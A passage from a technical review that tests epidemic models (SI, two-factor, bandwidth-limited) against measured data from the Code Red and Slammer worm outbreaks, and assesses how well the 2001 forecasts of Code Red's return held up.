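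Goldsmith's network recorded a similar decline, of 10 percent by 23:00 UTC. Its count fell much more steeply in the last hour. A slow clock would explain both this steeper fall and the curve's initial rise, which came about a quarter of an hour early.

The SI model has no removal and a constant scan rate, so it can't produce this decline. The programmed stop at midnight explains only a little of it. The worm took the date from the machine it was running on, so copies on machines with fast clocks would have stopped early. That might affect the last hour but not the two hours before it.

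### The two-factor model

Zou and colleagues proposed two causes for the decline. People were cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines, and the worm's own traffic was overloading routers and slowing its spread. Their two-factor model puts each machine in one of four groups:

- S, susceptible machines
- I, infectious machines, which are infected and still scanning
- R, machines removed after they were infected
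- Q, machines removed before the worm reached them, for example by patching.

The four numbers add up to N. The machines ever infected are J = I + R. The equations are

dS/dt = −β(t) S I − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t) S I − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

dQ/dt = μ S J

β(t) = β0 (1 − I/N)^η.

The term β(t) S I is the number of new infections per unit of time. At the start, β(t) equals β0, and β0N corresponds to K. As in the SIR model, γ is the removal rate.

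The term μSJ is the rate at which uninfected machines are protected. Zou and colleagues assumed that awareness of a worm spreads much as the worm does. In their model, patching therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the number of victims grows, and slows again when few unprotected machines are left.

The last equation models congestion by lowering the infection rate as more machines scan. The parameter η sets the strength of this effect, and an η of 0 means no slowdown. Setting η, γ and μ all to 0 gives the SI model.

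The published solution starts with one infected machine out of N = 1,000,000 and uses η = 3, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06/N and β0 = 0.8/N. The number of infectious machines peaks at t = 29 in the model's unspecified unit of time.

The condition for the peak follows from the second equation, which can be written as

dI/dt = [β(t) S − γ] I.

The number of infectious machines rises while the bracket is positive and falls while it is negative, so the number peaks when S = γ/β(t). At any turning point, I is momentarily constant, so β(t) is too, but S is still falling. The bracket is therefore changing from positive to negative. This makes every turning point a maximum, so there is only one peak.

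Congestion makes infections peak earlier, while more machines are still susceptible. If the infection rate stayed constant, infections would increase until the number of susceptible machines fell to γ/β0, which is 62,500, or 6 percent of the total. In a numerical solution with the published parameters, about 39 percent of machines are infectious at the peak, and β(t) has fallen to 22 percent of its starting value. The threshold γ/β(t) is then about 280,000, so infections begin to fall while 28 percent of the machines are still susceptible.

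Zou and colleagues compared I(t) with the number of different addresses that scanned Eichman's and Goldsmith's networks each hour, averaged over the two networks. The curves match well from noon to midnight UTC, including the decline. They concluded that the classical model always overestimates how far a worm will spread.

### How much of the improvement is real

A model with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better. The logistic curve has three when its height is free, and the two-factor model has six. Three of the six set the shape: η and the ratios of β0N and μN to γ. The other three are the starting time, the length of a unit of model time and the height. Neither axis is fixed in advance. On the vertical axis, the model's peak of roughly 390,000 infectious machines has to correspond to about 116,000 addresses seen in an hour. A good fit is not surprising when six numbers can be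 adjusted to match 12 points on a smooth curve.

Zou and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the parameters to make the solution match the Code Red data, and that predicting future worms would require a way to determine the parameters in advance. They did not hold back part of the day's data as a test or apply the same parameters to another worm.

Their own paper also shows that different rules for patching and congestion can produce nearly the same curve, so the curve can't show which rules are correct. Besides the equations, they ran a simulation in which the number of removed machines is always half the number ever infected, and the wait between infection attempts grows with the square of the share ever infected. They called the two resulting curves "consistent and well matched".

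Only removal, such as by patching, can reduce the number of infectious machines, but congestion can reduce the number of scans that reach a monitoring network, and so the number of machines detected in an hour. A decline in scans or detected machines could therefore come from patching, congestion or both, and separating the two causes requires other evidence.

#### Evidence on congestion

Zou and colleagues relied on notices from a router manufacturer. Scans to unusual addresses had filled the memory of some routers, mostly at the edges of the network, and caused them to restart. Global routing was also reported to be unstable during the outbreak, although a later study found that it had coped well. None of this evidence measures how much the worm slowed down.

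Code Red's scans produced modest traffic. Blanchard (2001), in *RE: 3+ hours into "Code Red" (BST)*, reported that scans made up half the traffic on one of his company's lines at the height of the outbreak, but the line need not have been full. Half a million connection requests an hour, at 40 bytes each, use about 45 kilobits a second, or 3 percent of the capacity of a T1 line like his.

Eichman's counts allow a direct test of the slowdown, because he recorded how many of his addresses the scans hit. In the peak hour his network received about 507,000 scans above the background, or 7.7 for each of its 65,536 addresses. If the worm had picked a new random address for each scan, the scans would have missed only about 30 addresses. They missed more than 4,600, almost certainly because Windows repeats an unanswered connection request twice, so each attempt appears in his log as three scans.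 That makes 169,000 attempts, or 2.6 per address, which should have hit about 60,600 addresses if the targets were random, and Eichman counted 60,881. The same calculation comes within about 6 percent of his count for every hour from 11:00 EDT until the worm stopped.

Since Code Red chose addresses at random, a vulnerable machine anywhere on the Internet would also have received about 2.6 attempts an hour, or one every 23 minutes. In the models, this rate is β(t) I(t), which gives each of them a prediction:

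- In the SI model at saturation, the rate equals K, so a machine receives 1.8 attempts an hour, or one every 33 minutes.
- In the two-factor model at its peak, the rate is 0.22 × 0.39 of its starting K. If a unit of model time is 25 minutes, which makes the early growth match the observed 1.8 per hour, a machine receives one attempt every six hours.

The SI model is about 30 percent too low, and the two-factor model is too low by a factor of 15. Changing the time unit can't correct the two-factor model's error, because the unit would have to be under two minutes, and the whole epidemic would then be over within an hour or two.

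The number of scans per attacking machine supports the same conclusion. On both networks it stayed between 4.2 and 4.8 from 10:00 EDT until midnight UTC, apart from one hour in which Eichman's count of machines looks wrong. If every machine had slowed to 22 percent of its original rate, most would have hit a given network no more than once an hour, and the number of scans per machine would have dropped towards three. A slowdown of only 25 percent would be hard to detect this way.

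Congestion could have stopped infections without stopping scans, for instance if routers near the victims failed after the connection request got through. But about 14 of every 15 attempts on vulnerable machines would then have had to fail, and no report of router trouble from that day suggests failures on that scale.

#### Evidence on removal

Removal has better support. *Wide-scale Code Red Damage Assessment and Report* (Jon O., 2001) describes a program that connected back to more than 40,000 attacking machines. Its success rate dropped sharply from about 10:00 Pacific time on 19 July and kept falling for the next 12 hours. Jon O. thought administrators were finding the worm and taking machines offline, though he called the data "far from scientific". Overloaded servers could also have caused some of the failures.

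The telescope data are hard to interpret. Zou and colleagues read from a graph in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) that more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight. Moore and Shannon wrote that "many" machines had been patched, rebooted or filtered during the day, but Moore and colleagues changed this to "a few" in their paper a year later. Both papers add that most machines stopped in the last hour.

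Part of the uncertainty arises because the researchers counted a machine as inactive from the last time they saw it. Until 16:30 UTC, they recorded every packet sent to 1/256 of all Internet addresses, so they saw an active machine many times an hour. Then a filter installed to relieve a campus router cut off that feed. For the rest of the day, they had only a sample of the same traffic and complete records from two much smaller networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. An infected machine making 11 scans a second would hit those two networks about once every 50 minutes. A machine still scanning at midnight could easily have been last seen at 23:10, and would be counted as having stopped in the final hour.

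The change of instruments also affects the infection count. Measured growth slowed when about half the machines had been infected, earlier than in the logistic curve, and Zou and colleagues took this as evidence for their model. But the halfway point in the fits was 16:00 or 16:20 UTC, and the main feed ended at 16:30. After that, new victims took longer to appear in the data, which would have flattened the curve whether or not the worm was slowing down.

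Removal was also less permanent than the model assumes. In the model, machines in R and Q never become susceptible again, but a rebooted machine did, and at the height of the outbreak it was likely to be attacked again within about 23 minutes. If 150,000 machines had been removed for good, that would be 42 percent of the July victims, but Moore and colleagues found only 32 percent patched when the worm returned on 1 August. So a good part of the removal must have been something other than patching.

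Office hours may explain the decline on 19 July. In August, Moore and colleagues sorted the infected machines by time zone and found that their number rose sharply around 8 am local time and dropped in the afternoon and evening. They suspected that many were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The decline on 19 July took place between 3 pm and 8 pm US eastern time, when it was already later in Europe, and 44 percent of the victims were in the United States. People going home would have produced a decline even if nobody had patched anything. Neither model includes this effect. The two-factor model would count the machines as cleaned, although many of them would be back online, still unpatched, the next morning.

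### Nearly all, or about 60 percent

Staniford and colleagues based their claim of near saturation on the number of copies, which stopped increasing a few hours before the worm switched itself off. Zou and colleagues, who put the figure at roughly 60 percent instead, took the claim to refer to around 19:00 UTC.

The hour needs a small correction, because Staniford and colleagues mention 19:00 only as the Central time equivalent of midnight UTC. But the scans did level off between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC, so the disagreement about that hour is real.

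In the two-factor model, the 60 percent are the machines ever infected at about the time of the peak. The numerical solution for t = 29 divides all the machines as follows:

| Group | Share of N |
|---|---|
| Infected and still scanning | 39% |
| Infected, then removed | 22% |
| Removed before infection | 15% |
| Still susceptible | 24% |

Setting the model's number of machines, N, to a million doesn't affect these shares. Any large N gives the same curve, apart from a small shift in the starting time, as long as β0N and μN stay the same. As an estimate, though, a million is too high. With a unit of 25 minutes, about 72 percent of the machines would have been infected by midnight, or 720,000 against the 359,000 that Moore and Shannon counted. Paxson (2001), in *Re: Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm*, counted 293,000 attacking machines at about ten minutes before midnight, after first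 announcing 1.17 million because of an error in his method. Both counts are lower bounds, since some machines by chance never hit the monitored networks. The two-factor model matches the count of 359,000 if N is about 500,000.

The number of infections is consistent with both claims, since 359,000 could be nearly all of 360,000 vulnerable machines or 72 percent of 500,000. According to the survey that Zou and colleagues cite, there were about 6 million IIS servers, so the worm infected about 6 percent of them. Staniford's guess that the victims were probably a sizeable fraction of all IIS servers was therefore too high.

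Eichman's scan counts are more informative, because they show how often the worm tried to infect each address. From 9:00 to 15:00 EDT (13:00 to 19:00 UTC), his network received 1.37 million scans above the background. At three scans per attempt, that is seven attempts per address. A vulnerable machine that was online and reachable all day would have had about a 0.1 percent chance of escaping infection if every attempt worked, and a 3 percent chance if only half did.

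If the two-factor model is right, 28 percent of the machines not protected in advance were still uninfected at that point. That is possible only if more than four in five attempts to infect vulnerable machines failed. Staniford and colleagues were therefore probably right about machines that were online all day.

At 19:00 UTC it was 3 a.m. in China and Taiwan and 4 a.m. in Korea, and these places together had a fifth of the July victims. Office computers that were switched off there could not catch the worm until somebody turned them on, and by the start of the working day the worm had stopped spreading or was about to. Moore and Shannon thought that it would have infected more machines if it had continued past midnight UTC. That is compatible with near saturation at 19:00 if N means the vulnerable machines online at the time. If N includes every vulnerable machine that would come online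 within a day, the infected share was lower, but congestion was not the reason.

To settle the question, somebody would have had to probe a random sample of Internet addresses that evening and count the web servers that were vulnerable but not infected, and nobody seems to have done so. The survey by Moore and colleagues began on 24 July and covered only machines the worm had already infected, so it can't show how many vulnerable machines the worm missed. A complete telescope record after 16:30 UTC would also have helped. Steady new infections in time zones where it was daytime all along would favour Zou and colleagues, while late infections mainly in places where people were just starting work would mean that the worm had already run out of targets elsewhere.

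## Slammer's first minutes measured against the logistic curve

Congestion stopped the growth of Slammer's scanning within about three minutes, though it had played little part in the end of Code Red's first day eighteen months earlier. The timeline below combines the account by Moore and colleagues with *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by the same six researchers.

| Time after release | Event |
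|---|---|
| 0 | Shortly before 05:30 UTC, the worm starts on a machine that nobody has identified |
| First 40 seconds or so | The number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds |
| Under 1 minute | Worm traffic fills the first local connections |
| 2 min 40 s | The most accurate recording of the outbreak breaks off |
| About 3 minutes | Worldwide scanning reaches its full rate, over 55 million scans a second |
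| 10 minutes | The worm has infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines, by the researchers' estimate |
| 30 minutes | Monitors have logged 74,856 infected addresses |
| 1 to 3 hours | Network operators block the worm's packets at many sites |

The blocking reduced traffic but came too late to prevent infections. This makes Slammer a cleaner test of the SI model than Code Red, since nobody had time to patch a machine, unplug it or shut it down for the night.

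### Waiting for replies and filling the line

Moore and colleagues call Code Red latency-limited because its threads spent most of their time waiting for replies. More threads would have helped only up to a point, since Windows needs memory for each one and time to switch between them. Slammer was bandwidth-limited, meaning that its main limit was the capacity of the infected machine's connection. Weaver and colleagues estimate that it could send about 280 scans a second for each megabit of upload capacity.

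Code Red and Slammer differed most when infected machines shared a connection. Code Red's 11 requests a second, at 40 bytes each, used about 3.5 kilobits a second. A hundred infected machines in one office could have shared a T1 line of 1.5 megabits a second and scanned a hundred times as fast as one machine. Slammer's early average of 4,000 packets a second used 13 megabits a second. Once one machine had filled a connection, a second machine behind it took a share of the same capacity and did not raise the worm's total scan rate. Paxson (2004), in *looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*, gave this as the reason Slammer's growth did not follow the usual logistic curve.

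### Where the curve stopped fitting

Moore and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the early scan counts from DShield. The curve matched the counts extremely well until the counts abruptly levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to connections that had run out of bandwidth and to networks that shut down under the load.

According to Weaver and colleagues, the worm behaved like a classic scanning worm for about the first 40 seconds, which is fewer than five doublings at one every 8.5 seconds. They were presumably counting from when monitors first noticed it, because a worm that starts on one machine and grows at that rate has infected only about 26 machines after 40 seconds, too few to fill many connections. The match is good evidence of steady doubling, and the researchers saw no sign that the worm had started from a prepared list of targets.

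Slammer's first minutes are much weaker evidence for the S shape. The worm's scan rate levelled off at 55 million a second, which 13,750 infected machines would produce at 4,000 scans a second each. That is about 18 percent of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. At that point a logistic curve is only 18 percent below the exponential curve that matches its early growth, a gap that would be hard to see in noisy counts. Congestion set in before the upper part of the S could be tested.

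The logistic curve badly overestimates Slammer's peak scan rate. If all 75,000 machines had kept up 4,000 scans a second, they would have produced 300 million scans a second, over five times the observed peak. Both inputs are rough, but the doubling time gives a similar figure without them. In the SI model, K equals the total scan rate of all vulnerable machines divided by 2^32, so that total is K × 2^32. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means a K of 0.082 per second and a total of 350 million scans a second. The published uncertainty of one second either way gives a range of 310 to 400 million. At 404 bytes a packet, 350 million scans a second would have needed 1.1 terabits a second of capacity, compared with about 180 gigabits a second for the observed peak.

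In the SI model, scanning levels off only because the worm runs out of machines to infect. If each machine had kept scanning at its early rate, a plateau at 55 million scans a second would mean that only about 14,000 machines were vulnerable, but monitors logged more than five times as many infected addresses within half an hour. The average infected machine must have slowed down, to about 730 scans a second if all 75,000 were active, because the machines were competing for network capacity. Late infection of machines on slow connections can't explain the drop, because random scans find machines on slow and fast connections equally early.

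The plateau therefore reflects congestion and can't be used to estimate how many vulnerable machines were still uninfected. Total scanning could have stayed near 55 million scans per second whether the worm had infected half of the vulnerable machines or all of them.

Some of the abruptness may come from the monitors. If a network's connection fails, its firewall stops logging scans even if the worm is still sending them. Weaver and colleagues report that some equipment at the edge of the Internet failed and briefly interrupted their own data. But the main backbones generally kept up, and several monitors went on receiving packets at the full rate. The plateau itself was real, since all the datasets with known coverage confirmed the estimate of 55 million.

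### How soon the worm had infected 90 percent

Nobody counted infected machines minute by minute, mainly because of the worm's faulty random number generator. Slammer computed each number x' from the previous one, x, with the formula

x' = (214013 x + b) mod 2^32.

Two programming errors made b a multiple of four. Since 214013 is one more than a multiple of four, x' and x leave the same remainder when divided by four. The first of the four numbers in the resulting Internet address also has that remainder, so a copy whose first target began with 131 could go on to addresses beginning with 3, 7 or 11, but never 130 or 132. No copy could reach more than a quarter of all addresses, and some could reach far fewer, so many infected machines never scanned the monitored networks.

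The monitors recorded other infected machines late. They effectively covered one address in 16,384 (2^14), so even with a sound random number generator, a machine making 730 scans a second would take 22 seconds on average to hit a monitored address. If 20 infected machines shared one megabit per second of upload capacity, each would take nearly 20 minutes on average.

The most accurate record came from an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet it received. Logging failed temporarily 2 minutes 40 seconds into the outbreak, just before scanning reached its full rate. The other datasets were samples, too imprecise to show changes over a few seconds. The 74,856 addresses are therefore a total for half an hour, with no reliable infection times. There was also no separate count of vulnerable machines from which to calculate the percentage infected.

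The estimate of the total scan rate is more reliable. If the worm sends S scans a second at random, a given address escapes for t seconds with probability e^(−St / 2^32). The time needed to reach 90 percent of addresses is then

t = (2^32 × ln 10) / S.

At 55 million scans a second, the worm would reach 90 percent of addresses in three minutes. Moore and colleagues give "a little more than 10 minutes" for the same rate, without a derivation, and Weaver and colleagues say in their slides that the worm could scan the Internet in under ten minutes. In ten minutes at the full rate, the average address would receive 7.7 scans, and fewer than one in 2,000 would receive none. Reaching 90 percent would take ten minutes if the worm sent about 16 million scans a second. The faulty generator doesn't explain the difference, because most copies had address lists too long to repeat within ten minutes.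 Perhaps the researchers left a wide margin for lost packets.

The formula also gives a rough time for infecting 90 percent of vulnerable machines. The first scan to reach a vulnerable machine infects it, so infecting 90 percent takes about 9.9 billion scans in total, however quickly the worm sends them. Sending that many takes three minutes at the full rate. Slammer reached this rate about three minutes after release and stayed near it, so it probably infected 90 percent of vulnerable machines between three and six minutes after release. This assumes that packets reached vulnerable machines as easily as they reached the monitors. For the worm to need the full ten minutes, about two thirds of its packets would have had to be lost once congestion began.

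If Slammer started on one machine, followed the logistic curve until it was sending 55 million scans a second, and then stayed at that rate, it would have infected 62 percent of vulnerable machines after three minutes and 90 percent after 4 minutes 44 seconds. Without congestion, it would have infected 90 percent in 2 minutes 45 seconds. The logistic curve therefore overestimates the peak scan rate by a factor of about six, but underestimates the time to infect 90 percent by only about two minutes. The claim that Slammer infected over 90 percent within ten minutes is probably true, and the actual time was probably shorter.

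### Models with networks that share a connection

After the outbreak, several groups added link capacity to the epidemic equations. Li, Jiwasurat and colleagues, in *Emulation of “single-packet” UDP Scanning Worms in Large Enterprises*, give the basic rule. If n infected machines can each send R scans a second over a connection with room for B, their combined rate is

s(n) = min(R n, B).

Kesidis (2005), in *PSU worm modeling and emulation project*, models the Internet as a fast core with M separate networks attached, each with C vulnerable machines behind one connection. For simplicity, he assumes that the first machine infected in a network fills the network's connection at once, so any network with at least one infected machine sends σ scans a second.

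Let y_i be the number of networks with exactly i infected machines, and Y the number with at least one. The total scan rate is S = σY, and the equations are

dy_0/dt = −S C y_0 / 2^32

dy_i/dt = S [(C − i + 1) y_(i−1) − (C − i) y_i] / 2^32, for i from 1 to C − 1

dy_C/dt = S y_(C−1) / 2^32.

A network moves from i infected machines to i + 1 when a scan hits one of the C − i that are still clean. Adding up every equation except the first gives

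dY/dt = (σC / 2^32) Y (M − Y).

This is the SI model with networks in place of machines. The total scan rate still follows a logistic curve, but it levels off at σM because each network counts only once.

Infections continue after scanning has levelled off. A network is clean only if all C of its machines are clean, so the infected share of networks is 1 − (1 − a)^C, where a is the infected share of machines. With C = 18, 90 percent of networks are infected, and scanning is at 90 percent of its ceiling, when the worm has infected only 12 percent of machines.

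Kesidis set three parameters from the Slammer data: σ = 15,000 scans a second, C = 18 and M = 4,099. Multiplying C by M gives about 73,800 vulnerable machines. The value of C is also the factor by which scanning per infected machine fell during the outbreak. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* (Kesidis, Hamadeh and Jiwasurat, 2005) says that its models accurately match Slammer's total scan rate, and *A model of the spread of randomly scanning Internet worms* (2008) makes the same claim. But Li and colleagues, who include Kesidis, write that the version with identical networks overestimated the total scan rate, and that only a more general version matched it.

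The equations support the less favourable assessment. The first and third rows of the table use the observed doubling time, and every model starts with one infected machine.

| Model | Initial doubling time | Peak scans per second | Time to 90% of peak rate | Machines infected by then | Time to 90% of machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, 75,000 machines | 8.5 s | 350 million | 2 min 45 s | 90% | 2 min 45 s |
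| Identical networks, Kesidis's values (C = 18) | 2.7 s | 61 million | 41 s | 12% | 3 min 13 s |
| Identical networks, C = 6.4 | 8.5 s | 55 million | 2 min 22 s | 30% | 4 min 55 s |
| Observed | 8.5 s | over 55 million | full rate at about 3 min | unknown | under 10 min (estimate) |

With Kesidis's values, the peak is about right, but the worm initially spreads three times too fast and its scanning levels off far too early. The growth rate in this model is C times the ceiling, divided by 2^32, so matching both the observed growth and peak requires a C of about 6.4. With that value, each infected network sends about 4,700 scans a second, close to the early average of 4,000 that Moore and colleagues estimated. The model now reaches 99 percent of its peak rate after 2 minutes 51 seconds, near the observed three minutes. This is mildly encouraging, because the time of the peak was not used to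 choose the values. However, chance alone could shift the time of the peak by about 15 seconds, and the exact moment of release is unknown.

With C at 6.4, the scan rate per machine can fall only 6.4-fold, not 18-fold. The 18-fold figure is doubtful because it depends on how many machines were infected in the first minutes, which Weaver and colleagues said they could not estimate. Monitors detected infected machines late or not at all, so dividing the total scan rate by the number detected would make each machine seem faster than it was, most of all at the start. Kesidis himself attributes much of the oscillation in the per-machine curves to measurement error.

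#### Scaled-down simulations and unequal networks

Weaver, Hamadeh, Kesidis and Paxson used simulation to study the problem in 2004. A scaled-down simulation shrinks the address space and the vulnerable population by the same factor, so a random scan is as likely to find a victim as on the real Internet. But the worm peaks sooner because it needs fewer doublings to spread from one machine to the whole population. At one hundredth of full size, Slammer would peak nearly a minute early.

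One version of the simulation grouped machines into equal-sized clusters, each behind its own connection. Kesidis reports that its results were similar to those of his equations. As with the earlier simulators, this agreement tests only the mathematics.

The more general model has several classes of network. Li, Hamadeh and colleagues, in *Emulating sequential scanning worms on the DETER testbed*, write the total scan rate as

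S = Σ_j Σ_i σ_(j,i) y_(j,i),

where y_(j,i) is the number of networks of class j with i infected machines, and σ_(j,i) is the rate at which each of them scans. The equations for each class have the same form as before, with C_j vulnerable machines per network. Letting σ_(j,i) rise with i represents connections that fill gradually.

For Slammer, the researchers used Internet routing data to sort networks into classes by their number of vulnerable machines, and gave every class the same link capacity. Kesidis reports that this version of the model closely matched both the total scan rate and the scan rate per infected machine. It should fit better than a model with identical networks, because random scans tend to hit networks with many vulnerable machines first, and later hits there add no scanning, so growth slows sooner. But the class sizes came from data on the outbreak itself, and nobody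 had measured the capacity of the connections.

The model still needed tuning when Li and colleagues applied it to another worm, Witty. They assumed 12,000 vulnerable machines in 3,000 networks of four, because they believed few organisations had installed many copies of the affected firewall software. They let each network's scan rate rise from 1,800 to 2,400 a second, then tried several rates at which machines crashed and kept the one that fitted best. The simulated peak was only slightly too high. Early on, the real worm spread faster than the simulated one, probably because it had started on many machines at once. Starting the simulation with more infected machines would correct this but add another number to adjust.

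Tuning these models was reasonable because the researchers wanted realistic worm traffic for testing the defences of a single network. A curve fitted to Slammer is enough for that, whether or not it could have predicted the worm's spread. If the worm sends S scans a second worldwide, a network with A addresses should receive about S × A / 2^32 of them.

### Serazzi and Zanero's compartment model

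Serazzi and Zanero put the bottleneck elsewhere. They divided the Internet into autonomous systems, the separately run networks of providers, universities and large companies, and assumed that the worm spreads freely inside each system while the connections between systems fill up. If system i has N_i vulnerable machines, of which a share a_i is infected, then

da_i/dt = K [a_i N_i/N + Q_i Σ_(j≠i) Q_j a_j N_j/N] (1 − a_i).

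The first term in the square brackets represents attacks from inside the system, and the sum represents attacks from the other systems. Q_i is the share of packets that gets through the connection of system i:

Q_i = (B_i / b_i) (1 − e^(−λ b_i / B_i)).

Here b_i is the traffic the worm would send over the connection if nothing limited it, B_i is the connection's capacity, and λ sets how sharply the connection fills. If every Q_i is 1, the equations for all the systems add up exactly to the SI model.

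Serazzi and Zanero solved the equations numerically, then let some overloaded connections fail at random. The simulated scan counts rose to a small peak and oscillated, which they considered very similar to DShield's record of Slammer. They compared the two only by eye and gave no measure of error. They also didn't report the capacities used in the runs or put a unit on the time axis, so the model can't be checked against Slammer's 8.5-second doubling time or its peak of 55 million scans per second.

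They concluded that failing connections could explain the plateau in scanning, but that the plateau did not imply a similar slowdown in infections. This is partly right, since infections did continue after scanning levelled off. But if scanning is at a sixth of the rate that the logistic curve predicts, each clean machine receives a sixth as many attacks, which slows infection too. The delay was short in absolute terms because an unhindered Slammer would have finished spreading within another minute or so.

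Their equations also slow infections too much for a worm like Slammer. On infected networks, Slammer's traffic was mostly outgoing, but the equations treat both directions of a connection as equally congested. A packet has to pass two such connections, so it arrives with probability Q_i Q_j. At Slammer's peak, a network with 256 addresses received about three scans (11 kilobits) a second, while a single infected machine inside could fill the outgoing direction. Even a network with 65,536 addresses received only about 2.7 megabits a second. Where a connection carried the two directions separately, most incoming scans should have got through unless the equipment failed.

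To predict the plateau in advance, a modeller would have needed to know the capacity of each connection and the number of vulnerable machines behind it. In May 2004, more than 15 months after the outbreak, Paxson was still asking network operators for the speeds of the connections that Slammer's victims had shared.

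## Forecasts made before the outbreaks they described

The best-documented worm forecasts concern Code Red's return on 1 August 2001, because mailing-list archives preserved both the accurate and the inaccurate ones. Later forecasts described kinds of worm that did not yet exist, and two of them were tested when Slammer and Witty appeared.

### Code Red's return

Code Red's author had programmed it to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, then flood a White House web address with traffic, and then go dormant. In late July people disagreed about whether dormant copies would become active again. Paul (2001), in *Correction*, reported, based on a laboratory test, that they would not. A day later Paul withdrew the claim because his test machine contained a file that stops the worm from spreading.

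On 26 July 2001, CERT/CC, the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *CERT Advisory CA-2001-23 Continued Threat of the "Code Red" Worm*. The centre forecast that the worm would start spreading again at 00:00 GMT on 1 August and would probably infect nearly all vulnerable machines by 2 August. It estimated that, starting from a single machine, the worm could do this in under 18 hours.

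Other warnings were more dramatic. In a joint *Public Alert about the Code Red worm* (2001), CERT/CC, Microsoft, the US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center and others warned that the worm "has mutated so that it may be even more dangerous" and could disrupt online business and email. Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001) reported that an industry representative at a press conference on 30 July thought it could affect "all of our infrastructures". InformationWeek's *NIPC, Microsoft, Security Vendors Attempt To Avoid Code Red Disaster* reported that Ronald Dick, the Center's director, said Code Red could infect half a million servers in a day.

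Researchers disagreed about the worm's return. On the same day, k claffy of CAIDA forecast 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines "within a few hours" in *Re: Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?* (2001). In *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, Bellovin doubted CERT/CC's view that machines with wrong clocks could restart the outbreak. Three hours after the worm was due back, when almost no activity was visible, Staniford expected it to spread much more slowly than in July and reach far fewer machines, if it took off at all (*Re: Code Red, anyone?*, 2001).

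The worm did return, from a very small base. Goldsmith's network had received about 550,000 scans an hour at the July peak. It logged 92 in the first hour of the restart, about its normal background, and 13,085 in the hour from 06:00 eastern time. Extrapolating that growth back to midnight UTC gives around ten infected machines. That small number fits the explanation that wrong clocks had kept the worm alive, which Bellovin had doubted and Staniford and colleagues later accepted. Some dormant copies may also have reactivated later, since Houle (2001), in *Code Red growth stats*, reported that copies in CERT's laboratory did so at varying times, hours after midnight.

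Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the day. New infections peaked at 29,710 in the hour from 14:00 UTC and slowed after 17:00 as the worm ran out of targets. CERT/CC was therefore right about the timing. The range claffy gave was right, but the worm took roughly 15 hours to infect the first 100,000 machines. Dick's figure was nearly double the actual count. *Code Red Worm Squirms Quietly* (Olavsrud, 2001) reported little sign of an Internet meltdown that day. There was no new mutation either, and the copies that Staniford and another researcher caught were all the July version.

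#### A forecast in the middle of the outbreak

Staniford and colleagues published a K of 0.7 per hour for August, but they fitted it after the worm had levelled off. An estimate that Staniford posted earlier that day, at 17:00 UTC, is closer to a forecast. He put K at about 0.75, based on Goldsmith's hourly table, which ended about six hours before he posted. He inferred that there were about 45 percent as many vulnerable machines as in July, and expected saturation "early this afternoon", California time.

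If the ceiling was 45 percent of July's, the worm had reached about 5 percent of it when the table ended. With a K of 0.75, it would then reach the halfway point at about 14:20 UTC and 99 percent at about 20:30, or 1:30 pm in California. These times assume that Goldsmith's "EST" means summer time. New infections should peak at the halfway point, which falls within CAIDA's two busiest hours, 14:00 to 16:00 UTC.

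Staniford (2001), in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, pointed out that he had estimated the rate before his data showed any sign of saturation, so his forecast was a fair test of the equation. But he posted it after the halfway point had passed, too late to be useful as a warning. Sixteen minutes before his post, claffy (2001), in *Code Red growth stats*, had reported that exponential growth seemed to have ended about an hour earlier, though she suspected that her overloaded monitor had caused the apparent slowdown.

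The estimate of K also contained an error. Goldsmith had written that traffic was growing by about 75 percent an hour, and Staniford took this as confirmation that K was 0.75. That growth rate corresponds to a K of ln 1.75, or 0.56. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of Goldsmith's counts gives 0.60 to 0.65. The error moved the forecast halfway point by less than half an hour, because a lower K also implies fewer vulnerable machines, so fewer infections are needed to reach halfway.

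#### How many vulnerable machines had gone

The fall in K from 1.8 to 0.7 implies that 61 percent of the vulnerable machines had gone, nearly twice the 32 percent that CAIDA found patched in its survey. But CAIDA's figure is a share of only the servers that answered. Many of the 10,000 addresses that Moore and colleagues probed each day refused the connection or never replied. The researchers suggested that this was because of filtering, changed addresses, and owners switching off their web servers.

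The scale on their graph of all the probes stops at 35 percent, so unpatched servers never made up more than about a third of the addresses tried. If the worm could not reach any of the silent machines, at most about a third of July's victims were still vulnerable. If silent machines were patched as often as the others, 68 percent of the victims were still vulnerable. The 39 percent implied by K is near the bottom of this range.

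The peak rate of new infections, KN/4 in the SI model, is another check. Because K is proportional to N, the peak rate is proportional to N². It fell from at least 120,000 an hour in July to 29,710 in August, a factor of four, so N fell by at least half. CAIDA's monitor had problems on 1 August, and the true fall may have been somewhat smaller as a result.

Some of the missing machines were probably switched off. The fastest growth in July came during the American working morning, but much of the exponential phase in August came during the American night, when many of the office desktops among the victims would have been off. A fall in K therefore can't be used to count repaired machines, although Staniford and colleagues used it that way when they wrote that slightly more than half the systems had been fixed.

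This also makes the size forecast hard to score. Forty-five percent of July's 359,000 is about 160,000 machines, well below the 275,000 addresses CAIDA counted. But that count ran for 24 hours, compared with 14 in July, and counted some machines more than once because their addresses changed. Over the next two weeks, no ten-minute period had more than 143,000 active addresses. The forecast of 160,000 was about right as an estimate of machines infected at the same time.

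A warning can also make its forecast fail if people act on it. This effect was small, according to the survey's figures. The patched share rose by about ten percentage points in the last week of July, and without that rise K would have been about 15 percent higher. The survey can't show how many owners responded by disconnecting their machines or filtering traffic.

Staniford forecast that after the outbreak, infected machines would keep scanning until somebody fixed them, and that rebooting would help for only "an hour or two". The latter estimate follows from the SI model, which gives one infection attempt every 1.4 hours at saturation when K is 0.7. He was right that the worm would persist. A year later, he and his colleagues reported that Code Red was still returning every month, stronger each time, and that they did not know why.

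### The 2002 forecast of faster worms

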